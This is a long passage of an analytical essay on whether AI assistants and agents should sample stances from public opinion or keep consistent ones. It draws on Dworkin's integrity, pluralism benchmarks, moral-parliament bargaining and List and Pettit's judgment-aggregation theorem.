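Dworkin concluded that people must care about a further political ideal, which he called integrity. He compared his reasoning to that of astronomers who inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of other planets. Integrity requires a government to "speak with one voice", extending to everyone the standards of justice that it uses for some. A state with a checkerboard law cannot do this, because it must endorse a principle about abortion to justify punishing one woman and reject the same principle to justify leaving another alone.

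The sampler in the benefits office has this defect because it has to accept one reading of the rules to refuse one applicant, and reject that reading to pay another with an identical file.

### Whether an assistant needs integrity

Dworkin's argument is about states that use force. *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (Waldron, 2019) describes integrity as a moral condition for enforcing the law and for people's obligation to obey it. A chatbot that gives its opinion on voting doesn't force anyone to do anything. An agent that denies people benefits or closes their accounts has power much closer to the kind Dworkin had in mind.

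Dworkin also did not think a whole society must speak with one voice. Waldron cites a later essay in which Dworkin argued that individuals' separate decisions, which together form a society's ethical climate, are not acts of government. Waldron's earlier article *The Circumstances of Integrity* (1997) mentions a similar idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought a variety of voices in the community was good for freedom because it gives dissenters somewhere to turn.

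A widely used assistant falls somewhere between a government and one newspaper among many, but it is hard to say where. Like a newspaper, it has no power to punish people for disagreeing with it. But a single company decides how all its copies answer, so even if their answers are sampled to vary, they don't come from independent speakers. The requirement of integrity seems weak for opinions in conversation and strong for decisions about people's money or rights.

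Waldron also doubts Dworkin's analogy between personal and political integrity. Dworkin began with the integrity we admire in people who stick to their principles, even when we disagree with them, and asked the same of the state. Waldron thinks we value integrity in a person for quite different reasons than we value it in politics. Machines can also have equal treatment or a stable character without the other. A simple program that follows published eligibility rules treats all applicants alike, though it has no character to speak of, and an agent with a very stable character could consistently favour its friends. Equal treatment is an argument for consistent verdicts, which a developer can achieve without giving the system a personality.

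### Disagreement and compromise

In the 1997 article, Waldron argues that Dworkin was wrong to present integrity as a competitor to justice. He considers integrity a second-level principle, which people need because they disagree about what justice requires and more than one view of it shapes the law. According to the 2019 paper, integrity requires winners to treat their victory as a principle that binds them too, and to respect the decisions their opponents made when in power. The law then contains decisions from all sides, and everyone shares the burden of all of them.

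On this account, a system that speaks with one voice can still side with the minority on some questions. Suppose the public splits 60/40 on ten unrelated questions, with the same people in the minority each time. A system that always sides with the majority never gives the minority's answer. A per-query sampler gives it on four of the ten questions on average, but which questions those are varies by user. A developer could instead adopt the minority's position on four fixed questions for everyone. The minority would have the same share of the answers, and every user would get the same ones. Someone would still have to choose the four questions, and real political questions are seldom unrelated.

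Waldron admires Dworkin's argument but finds gaps in it. Dworkin tried to derive integrity from the conditions for legitimate coercion, but Waldron considers the long chain of steps neither clear nor compelling. In particular, Dworkin did not explain why treating people as equals requires keeping faith with past decisions that now seem mistaken. A government could instead adopt better principles and apply them consistently from now on.

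Defenders of compromise can build on the example of the prisoners. Someone who believes an abortion ban does terrible harm to women has a strong reason to prefer a law that covers half of them to one that covers them all. On Westmoreland's account of Dworkin's own reasoning, only a lasting majority that can expect to win most votes has good reasons of justice to reject every such compromise. Peters points out that real legislatures often have to choose between a compromise and no law. If people prefer the compromise, perhaps they do not value integrity as much as Dworkin supposed.

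These are good reasons for a losing side to accept a checkerboard law when nothing better is on offer. A developer is rarely in that position, because an assistant can present both sides of a question and an agent can often apply the same compromise to everyone. For example, a duty to vote that carries no fines is a compromise that treats all citizens alike. Crowe notes that people readily accept other kinds of political compromise, and Dworkin objects only to the arbitrary kind.

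### Whether justice is enough

Some critics agree that checkerboard laws are wrong but do not think integrity is needed to explain why. Westmoreland argues that Dworkin can deny that these laws are unjust only by treating justice as a matter of minimizing total injustice. The same reasoning would allow a state to convict an innocent person if this prevented more injustices than it caused. If people have rights that the state may not violate even to reduce total injustice, justice alone explains why checkerboard laws are wrong.

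Westmoreland adds that if a state really holds that it should minimise the number of injustices, a checkerboard law applies that one principle to everybody and so does not violate integrity. A developer defending sampling could similarly claim to follow a single principle, proportional representation, in every conversation, and that policy would be coherent even though the stances were not.

This defence works only if proportional representation is a good reason for what happens to each person. Peters holds that just treatment must rest on criteria relevant to the person, and that chance is not one except in special cases such as sharing out scarce goods, where Broome also defends lotteries. The defence therefore fails for the benefits agent. It better suits an assistant's opinions, where the draw does not deprive anyone of something they are owed.

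Peters sees integrity as merely an aspect of justice. When an official treats two identical people differently, we object because at least one of them must have been treated wrongly. So consistency is no virtue when the first decision was wrong. If an office wrongly refuses one applicant, refusing the next one as well wrongs a second person. Consistency for its own sake would also make people's treatment depend on who came first.

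Peters's argument still leaves room for stable systems, because a decision maker doesn't always have to choose between consistency and justice. Courts often do, because they decide one case at a time and cannot control what other judges have done. Peters compares a judge to a sailor who repairs a ship at sea, one plank at a time. A legislature can rebuild the whole ship in dry dock, so it can make the law both just and consistent. Even a court should make the decisions it controls at any one time consistent in principle.

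A developer resembles the legislature here because one update can change how every copy of a system handles a question. It doesn't have to let some copies keep making a mistake while others correct it. When the developer finds that the benefits agent has misread the rules, it should change the agent's decisions for everyone, even if they are then inconsistent with earlier ones.

Crowe thinks that integrity is valuable only as a means, and compares it to drafting a policy statement for a political party. Coherence is valuable when the statement has to match the party's platform, but loses that value if the party leaders want only what is politically expedient. On this view, an AI system needs integrity if its job is to carry out a set of principles. A simulated electorate has no such job, but an assistant does if its developer has published principles for it to follow.

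### What Anthropic and OpenAI aim for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and character it wants its models to have. Claude may change its tone or play a role on request, but its underlying values should stay the same, like an actor's across different parts. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on rules. It wants Claude to remain suitably uncertain between moral views rather than adopt a single ethical theory, and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other, which leaves many moral questions open even though the character is stable.

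On contested political questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information in neutral language, and it should be able to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. It should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked for its view, it may acknowledge having one and politely decline to share it. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so.

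Anthropic also wants Claude's stated reasoning to reflect the reasoning that produced its answer. Claude would break this rule if it secretly drew a stance from population opinion and then gave ready-made arguments for it. It could still argue for one side at a user's request, since both would know the argument isn't a sincere statement of opinion.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, deals more with conduct than with inner character. It includes rules that no user or business can override and defaults that they can change. By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly. It should not pursue its own agenda. It should generally argue from a particular point on the political spectrum if a user asks it to. OpenAI also wants its models to apply consistent standards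 in similar situations and not to change their position merely to agree with the user.

Both companies therefore combine fixed values with reticence. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, their assistants should be roughly Overton pluralists by default and steerable on request. Neither company asks its assistant to express opinions in the proportions the public holds them. An assistant that follows either document would normally answer the question about compulsory voting by explaining both sides, so it would have no stance to keep stable. However, the documents only describe what the companies intend, and models do not always behave that way.

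Withholding opinions also has limits. Somebody has to decide which questions are contested, and an assistant that treated the same question as open for one user and closed for another would again treat users unequally. An agent that must pay or refuse a benefit can't withhold its verdict, because its decision reveals it.

### People who change their minds

People also waver, and we do not usually conclude that they have no character. Waldron recounts that Dworkin, for example, wrote less and less about integrity after 1986 and barely mentioned it in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), a major synthesis of his philosophy. Dworkin also seemed to change his account of a famous case in which a court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim. In the 1960s, he had used the case to show that law includes moral principles as well as enacted rules, but in 1997 he defended the decision by appealing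 to what the legislators had intended. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer protested that this abandoned the point of the original argument.

Schauer could protest because Dworkin was still accountable for his earlier view. When a person changes her mind, others can ask why, and she can explain or admit a mistake. When an AI that samples its stances from population opinion gives a new answer, the only explanation is that it drew a different sample.

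People also tend to waver on questions they find difficult, whereas a sampler wavers on questions that divide the public. If half the public are wrong about something the evidence settles, the sampler will be wrong half the time, even if the underlying model can cite that evidence. If 95% of people agree about a very hard question, the sampler will almost always give their answer. Its inconsistency is therefore a poor guide to its uncertainty. A system that is unsure about compulsory voting can say so instead of varying its answer.

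Still, the fact that people waver is a good objection to the view that a system needs a settled stance on every question. Much of character consists of dispositions such as honesty, fairness and care with evidence, which can stay the same while opinions change. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people become different in some meaningful sense when their values change radically, but a new opinion about voting is rarely that radical a change.

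### Values that are stable and wrong

A stable character may also be a bad one, so Ajayi and colleagues require values to be reasonable as well as coherent. An agent with coherent but cruel values could be more dangerous than an erratic one, because it would apply them wherever it had the chance. As with the ten landlords, scale makes this worse, and Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices. Anthropic also asks Claude there not to undermine human oversight, partly because flawed training could give a model mistaken values that it isn't aware of.

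Once testers know what to look for, stable errors are easier to find than random ones. If an agent wrongly refuses a certain kind of application every time, one test reveals the error. If it refuses 40% of the time, one test has a 60% chance of missing the error, and testers need six tests to bring that chance below 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If a sampler expresses a dangerous opinion 2% of the time, they need 149 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

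In everyday use, stable errors can be harder to notice. Two applicants with identical files who receive different decisions can conclude, by Peters's reasoning, that at least one decision was wrong. But if the agent wrongly refuses both, comparing the decisions will not reveal the mistake. A consistent agent therefore needs outside checks, such as appeals to a human official or reviews by a system with different standards.

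## Ways to keep disagreement without a new draw for every question

A developer can make an assistant reflect public disagreement without changing its stance from one question to the next. The assistant could report how opinion divides, or present several views in every answer. It could keep one randomly chosen person's outlook for a whole conversation or longer. It could also adopt a compromise that representatives of the different views would accept.

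### Reporting how opinion divides

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue for second-order answers, which report the distribution of opinion instead of drawing a single answer from it. They imagine a system that, when asked whether Earth is flat or round, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%, with figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults. A second-order system would always answer that most people believe Earth is round, and that a minority too large to ignore believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence.

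Wagner and Abend's main objection to the sampler is that it hides the disagreement it should represent. About one user in ten is told with full confidence that Earth is flat, and learns nothing about what anyone else thinks. This would be a fault even if every opinion were legitimate. A user who hears that voting should not be compulsory cannot tell that 60% of the public disagree. Wagner and Abend say the report preserves the same information without hiding the disagreement. Their wording leaves out the percentages and the people who were unsure, but a system could easily include both.

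They also object that the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true. A model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance because 10% of people believe in it. A model that learned about people's beliefs from ordinary text may also misjudge how common those beliefs are, since people tend to write about what is unusual. For example, language models have a bias towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A good survey corrects for such biases but still measures only belief.

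Compulsory voting raises questions of both evidence and values. A system should rely on evidence, whatever the public thinks, to say whether compulsory voting increases turnout. But whether higher turnout justifies the loss of freedom is a question of values, so the 60/40 split gives the user information that she couldn't get from a study of turnout. The split doesn't show which side is right, so a bare percentage is a poor answer for someone who wants help making up her mind.

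Reports also fit better with how developers train assistants. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that always predicts heads is right 60% of the time, while one that predicts heads 60% of the time and tails 40% is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training that rewards correct predictions therefore pushes the model towards a single answer. But if the model is asked how likely heads is, the accurate answer is 60%, and the same training rewards it for saying so. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often inaccurate, though better than those computed from token probabilities. They also note that listing every option becomes impractical for long outputs such as stories.

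Wagner and Abend divide a prediction into an estimate of the distribution and a decision function that turns the estimate into one output. A second-order answer supplies the estimate and leaves the decision to the reader. The agent in the benefits office could tell a supervisor that caseworkers split 60/40 on how to read a rule, and for unusual cases it probably should. If no supervisor is available, the agent has to decide for itself and needs a decision function, such as always following the majority or drawing at random. Waiting for a supervisor is also a decision, because the applicant goes without money in the meantime.

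### Presenting both sides in one answer

An Overton answer states that people disagree and gives the reasons on each side. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that ordinary assistant training had already moved models toward such answers. They compared two versions of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model: the base version, which had only learned to predict text, and the chat version. Each answered 434 questions on controversial topics five times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's gave both. The chat model's five answers to a question also agreed with each other much more often than the base model's did.

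The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, so they had more room to present both sides. Lake and colleagues checked whether training had removed anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, they looked for content that appeared only in the base model's answers. GPT-4 rated most of the answers with such content as unhelpful.

This suggests a different reading of the finding that training moved Gemma away from the public's distribution of opinions. A model's answers can become more alike while each answer covers more views, and a survey question that allows only one choice will show only the first change. Sorensen and colleagues suggested that RLHF might lead models towards Overton pluralism if users prefer such answers, though they called for more research.

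### How much of the range models cover

Real disagreements often have more than two positions, so giving both sides of a yes-or-no question is a low standard. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead asked people whether a model's answer represented their own view. Their 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person worked through three of 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about matters such as family, religion and work.

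For each question, participants wrote down their view and rated eight models' answers from 1 (their view was not represented at all) to 5 (fully represented). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

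On gun control, the software found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted score, which counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, gives 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six. The results for all 60 questions were better, but still far from full coverage:

| | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
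|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any of the eight models covered it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

An answer that fully satisfied the largest group and nobody else would get a higher weighted score than seven of the eight models. Mentioning a view is evidently not enough to make the people who hold it feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

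The unweighted score has a weakness too, since a low score may partly reflect a failure to anticipate a few unusual opinions. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them belonged to three people, and some groups had only one member.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with people's ratings of the models' political slant from a separate study. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. This could mean that bland answers seem neutral because they leave out minority views. But with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

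Newer models did not do clearly better. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025, on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would have rated the answers. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, while o4-mini remained the best at 0.36. The predicted scores put models in much the same order as people's ratings did, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predicted score was 0.10 too high, a large error when only 0.17 separates the best model from the worst.

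Training a model to give several distinct perspectives may help more. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained this way outperformed larger models that were only prompted to give several perspectives. The trained models' answers were also much shorter, so wide coverage does not require a long answer.

The evidence is still thin. Only four of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's map of research on pluralistic alignment concern Overton pluralism, and none of the four covers countries or social groups separately. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that existing coverage measures do not show which topics models leave out.

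Coverage can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that breaks a crowd's responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell systematically when the user revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains that a flattering model may express every view somewhere across its conversations while each user hears mostly what she already thinks. An Overton assistant therefore needs a stable disposition to mention the other side, even when the user would rather not hear it.

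A developer also has to decide which views are common enough to include. If support from 10% of the population is enough, an Overton answer about the shape of Earth would have to include the flat-Earth view. Wagner and Abend's report handles this case better because it mentions the belief and says the evidence is against it.

### Keeping one person's outlook

Whole-outlook sampling still uses chance, but it draws a person rather than an answer. A formula from Wu and Bodhwani, who use it to relate groups to the population as a whole, shows why this can still match public opinion:

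P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P_H(y | x, g)

The share of the population that gives a particular answer to a question is the average of the shares within each group, weighted by group size. A system that picks a group with probability equal to its share of the population, and then answers as that group does, will match the population on every question. A group can be a single person. If 600 of 1,000 survey respondents favour compulsory voting and the system picks one respondent at random for each user, about 60% of users will get a system that favours it.

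The simplest way is to store one draw and reuse it. When a conversation starts, ordinary software picks a respondent, saves the choice, and adds that person's views to the model's instructions each time the user writes. If it saves the choice in the user's account, the model keeps the same outlook in later conversations.

A seeded draw can match each user to the same respondent every time without saving a choice for each user. Software usually produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If a user's account number is the seed and it selects respondent 417 today, it will select respondent 417 next year, as long as the list of respondents stays the same. If the developer replaces the survey, number 417 may be someone with quite different opinions, and the adviser's opinions will suddenly change too.

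The seed has to select a person rather than a separate answer to each question. If the software makes a new seed from the account number and the wording of each question, a user who repeats a question word for word will get the same answer, but a paraphrase may get the opposite one, and answers to related questions will still be independent of each other.

The system could give each user one random number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" to every question where that number is below the share of the public who say "yes". This method can still give contradictory answers. If 60% of people favour compulsory voting and the other 40% want a law against it, a user whose number is 0.3 will hear support for both. Copying a real person's answers avoids such contradictions unless that person holds both views.

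No survey asks about everything, so a model has to guess the rest of the person's views. Wu and Bodhwani warn that models given a demographic description may rely on stereotypes rather than on what such people prefer. Wagner and Abend are more hopeful, and suggest that choosing a persona and then generating text from it could preserve variety in long outputs.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gives some support to both. It compared reviews written by models with reviews written by humans. Asking a model to write as various described people matched the human mix of topics better than sampling at different temperatures did. With this method, Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.11. However, all the models covered a considerably smaller share of the human reviewers' overall perspectives than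 of their topics. The study compared sets of reviews, so it does not show whether a model would keep to one outlook through a long conversation.

### What remains arbitrary

Suppose two sisters ask the same assistant whether to support a bill for compulsory voting. If each has her own randomly drawn adviser, there is a 48% chance that they get opposite advice, and each may keep the same adviser for years. Each adviser can give reasons that fit the rest of its outlook, but nothing about the sisters explains why they got different advisers.

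Longer draws also concentrate cruel answers among fewer users. Suppose the same 2% of the population give a cruel answer to each of 50 questions, and every user asks all 50. With per-query sampling, 64% of users will hear at least one cruel answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but few will hear more than three. With one outlook per user, 98% will hear none and 2% will hear 50. It is hard to say which is worse, but using one outlook per user gives a developer more reason to screen the outlooks first.

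The developer could tell users that their adviser's outlook was chosen at random and let them pick another. This would remove much of the arbitrariness, but it would also make the system steerable. The mix of advisers would depend on users' choices, and many people would probably choose one who agrees with them.

This method helps less when an agent decides cases. If the agent in the benefits office draws a caseworker's outlook for each applicant, it will still treat identical files differently. Drawing one outlook for the whole office would make it treat applicants alike, but it would then apply one arbitrary caseworker's opinions when the developer could have looked for a better reading of the rules.

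### The moral parliament

A developer could work out what the sides would agree to instead of letting chance pick one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a method in 2006 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and Newberry and Ord developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

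Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and would enjoy them in that order. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20% in a strict rule against eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most probable, she will eat the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will have the linguine, which two theories with a combined credence of 50% allow. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly, but they admit the example lacks the detail to prove this.

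An AI developer could give each view seats in proportion to its public support. Newberry and Ord do not propose this, and the seats would then represent popularity rather than credence. Belief in a flat Earth would get ten of 100 seats, although nobody who knew the evidence would give it 10% credence. Allocating seats this way makes more sense for disagreements about values.

They favour proportional-chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The final draw works like random dictatorship, but the delegates negotiate first, so they may vote for a compromise. In the earlier example about fines for not voting, random dictatorship gave each side an expected value of 0.5. Delegates who can make deals would all vote for the compromise, a duty to vote without fines, and each side would get 0.9.

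The lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate. Suppose the seats in that example split 60/40. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, the 60 delegates can get their favourite, worth 1, so they have no reason to accept a compromise worth 0.9. If a lottery decides, insisting on their favourite is worth only 0.6 to them on average, so the compromise is better.

A real lottery could still select an option that almost everyone rejected. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't.

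With this change, the parliament makes the same decision every time it has the same seats, options and bargains. On a single yes-or-no question with no possible compromise, the side with 60 seats always wins. The minority can influence the result only if it can propose a compromise or trade votes on another issue.

### Trading votes across issues

Suppose the parliament has to decide on compulsory voting and on state funding for religious schools. Sixty delegates want compulsory voting and oppose the funding. Winning on voting is worth 10 to them, and winning on schools is worth 2. The other 40 want the opposite on both issues, and for them winning on voting is worth 2 and winning on schools is worth 10.

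With a separate draw for each issue, the larger group has a 60% chance of winning each time, so its expected value is 0.6 × 12, or 7.2. The smaller group's is 0.4 × 12, or 4.8. If each group instead gives up the issue it cares less about, both do better:

| | Value to the 60 delegates | Value to the 40 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each issue | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| A separate majority vote on each issue | 12 | 0 |
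| A trade that gives each group its more important issue | 10 | 10 |

Separate draws also have a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) of giving each group the issue it cares less about. Each group then gets a value of 2, although both would have preferred the trade. The 60 delegates would do even better by winning both votes, so they agree to the trade only because they expect a lottery. Once they agree, all 100 delegates vote for compulsory voting and the funding, and an AI system could apply both decisions to everyone.

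In other cases it is less clear what the delegates would agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, note that the parliamentary approach leaves so much unspecified that its behaviour is largely indeterminate, and they turn to bargaining theory. One standard rule from that theory, the Nash bargaining solution, measures how much each side gains from a deal compared with having no deal, and selects the deal with the largest product of gains. In the example, the trade gives gains of 2.8 and 5.2, and no other deal has a larger product.

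A smaller minority can trade votes and still lose both issues. If the seats split 90/10, separate draws are already worth 10.8 to the majority, so it will refuse the full trade but may accept a partial one. Under the Nash rule, the minority gives the majority its 10 votes on compulsory voting and receives 26 votes on schools, for a total of 36 there. A lottery would then give it a 36% chance of winning on schools, the issue it cares about most. But Newberry and Ord's parliament awards each issue to the option with the most votes, so the majority wins both.

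Newberry and Ord acknowledge other problems. When the parliament considers two options at a time, it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, for the same reason that majorities formed a cycle over the three colours. If it decides issues separately, it can make a series of decisions that every delegate considers worse than some other series. Deciding everything at once would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out the result. A developer would have to group related questions and accept that delegates will miss some worthwhile trades.

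Stances that come from trades are also awkward to justify. If a user asks why the state should fund religious schools, the true explanation is that the opponents of compulsory voting gave way on that issue in return. Coalition governments often adopt policies this way, but a trade gives the user no reason to think the policy is right. Bargaining therefore suits an agent's rules better than an assistant's opinions. In the benefits office, the two camps of caseworkers might agree to pay doubtful claims at once and check the documents within a month. The agent could then apply that rule to every applicant.

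## Does resampling make an agent contradict itself?

A per-query sampler settles each question separately, instead of settling related questions together as bargaining delegates do. If the questions are logically connected, its answers can be logically inconsistent as a set. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and it affects majority voting as well as random draws.

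### A court with three judges

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and otherwise he goes free. The judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
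| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the judges think there was a valid contract, most think the defendant breached it, and most think he isn't liable. These majority views are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Suppose an AI system answers for this court, and for each question it picks a judge at random and copies that judge's answer. It will say "yes" to the contract question with probability 2/3, to the breach question with probability 2/3, and to the liability question with probability 1/3. Because the draws are independent, we can multiply these probabilities:

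| Contract, breach, liable | Probability | Do the answers fit together? |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | 8/27 | no |
| yes, no, yes | 2/27 | no |
| no, yes, yes | 2/27 | no |
| no, no, yes | 1/27 | no |
| yes, yes, yes | 4/27 | yes |
| yes, no, no | 4/27 | yes |
| no, yes, no | 4/27 | yes |
| no, no, no | 2/27 | yes, though no judge gives them |

The system therefore contradicts itself 13 times in 27, or about 48% of the time. It would contradict itself every time if it always gave the majority's answer to each question, and never if it picked one judge and copied all three of that judge's answers.

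The three judges could be replaced by three groups, each a third of the public. One group wants both compulsory voting and votes for 16-year-olds, another wants only compulsory voting, and the third wants only votes for 16-year-olds. The probabilities are the same as with the judges.

These contradictions arise because the system treats connected questions separately. A system that draws a whole judge also uses chance, but it avoids them. When a system treats questions separately, though, chance can add contradictions that majority voting would avoid. In the earlier example, 60% of people favour compulsory voting, 50% favour fines for people who do not vote, and everyone who wants fines also wants compulsory voting. Majority voting is consistent here, however it breaks the tie on fines. A per-query sampler supports fines and opposes compulsory voting 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4).

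Majority voting doesn't produce a contradiction in this example because we can line people up from those who want fines to those who want no duty to vote, with the supporters and opponents of each proposal at opposite ends. List and Pettit report that whenever such an ordering exists and the number of people is odd, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its answers are as consistent as that person's. Independent draws can still contradict each other.

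A sampler can even contradict itself about a conclusion that everyone shares. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each claim has two supporters. A per-query sampler would always oppose the sacrifice, and 8 times in 27 it would also accept all three claims in favour of it.

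### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of at least two people who must judge two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and the denial of that combined claim. No procedure for forming the group's judgments can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own set is rational.
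- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments with each other.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's set of judgments is complete (it accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts every claim under discussion that follows from the ones it has accepted).

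The court example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a claim depends only on how many people support it, so claims with equal support must get the same verdict. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the first two imply that the defendant is liable, which contradicts the third. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant is liable, which implies the valid contract it rejected. The proof for larger groups uses the same idea.

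The theorem is about procedures that do not use chance, but it helps explain what each kind of sampling gives up. Per-query sampling gives everyone an equal chance of supplying each answer and treats all claims alike, but it gives up collective rationality. List and Pettit note that a group can avoid this problem by appointing one person whose judgments become the group's, though this violates anonymity. Whole-outlook sampling picks this person at random, so everyone has the same chance before the draw, but one person's views decide everything after it.

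Another solution they discuss is to give some questions priority. The court could vote on the contract and the breach, then work out liability from the results. A sampler could draw its answers to those two questions separately and deduce the third. Its answers would be consistent, but they would no longer match opinion on liability, the question that matters most to the defendant. It would find him liable 4 times in 9, although only one judge in three thinks he is. People also disagree about which questions should come first. Someone who is sure that the defendant should not be held liable may treat that as a reason to doubt that he breached a contract.

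A group can also give up completeness and accept only claims with very strong support. With three questions, requiring more than two-thirds support guarantees consistency. Fewer than a third of the group then rejects each accepted claim, so at least one person must accept all of them. In the court, however, no answer has more than two-thirds support, so the group would reach no verdict.

### Cycles in preferences

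In a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with two established results about combining preferences. The same difficulty arises with preferences. Among Ana, Bob and Carla, for example, two prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

If a system picks a person at random for each pair of colours, it chooses each of these majority preferences with probability 2/3. It chooses all three, forming a cycle, with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the reverse of all three, forming the opposite cycle, with probability (1/3)³, or 1/27. Its preferences are therefore cyclic one time in three, although none of the three people's are. Following the majority on every pair would always produce a cycle. Copying one person's whole ranking avoids cycles, and so does a maximal lottery, because it draws one colour from all three at once.

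Economists and statisticians have a standard way to explain varied choices without treating anyone as inconsistent. A random utility model describes the frequency of each choice as a mixture of consistent rankings:

P(a from S) = Σ w(R), summed over every ranking R that puts a first among the options in S

Here S is the set of options on offer and w(R) is the probability of ranking R. If Ana's, Bob's and Carla's rankings each have a weight of one third, the model gives the right probability for every pair of colours. The weights can represent the share of a population that holds each ranking, or one person's changing moods.

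The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, belongs to this family. As Halpern and colleagues explain, choices in this model come from underlying scores plus random noise. If we add noise to each option's score once, the noisy scores rank all the options, so no cycle is possible. If we add new noise for each comparison, cycles can appear. With three equally good options, the eight possible patterns of choices are equally likely and two are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 1/4.

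The choice frequencies from per-query sampling fit a random utility model perfectly, because they come from a population of people with consistent rankings. This fit doesn't show that the system's own choices are consistent, because the frequencies are the same whether it draws a ranking once or a new person for every pair. The fit shows only that the frequencies could have come from consistent people, which is not true of all frequencies. Suppose a system preferred red to blue 80% of the time, blue to green 80% of the time and green to red 80% of the time. These percentages add up to 240%, but any single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences, so no mixture of rankings can exceed 200%.

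### Contradiction and mere variation

A system that changes its answer to a question does not necessarily contradict itself. On a question that splits 60/40, a per-query sampler asked twice gives different answers 48% of the time. Those pairs are contradictions if we treat everything it has ever said as one set of claims, but we do not usually treat people that way. If someone supported compulsory voting in January and opposes it in June, we say she has changed her mind and take the later answer as her view.

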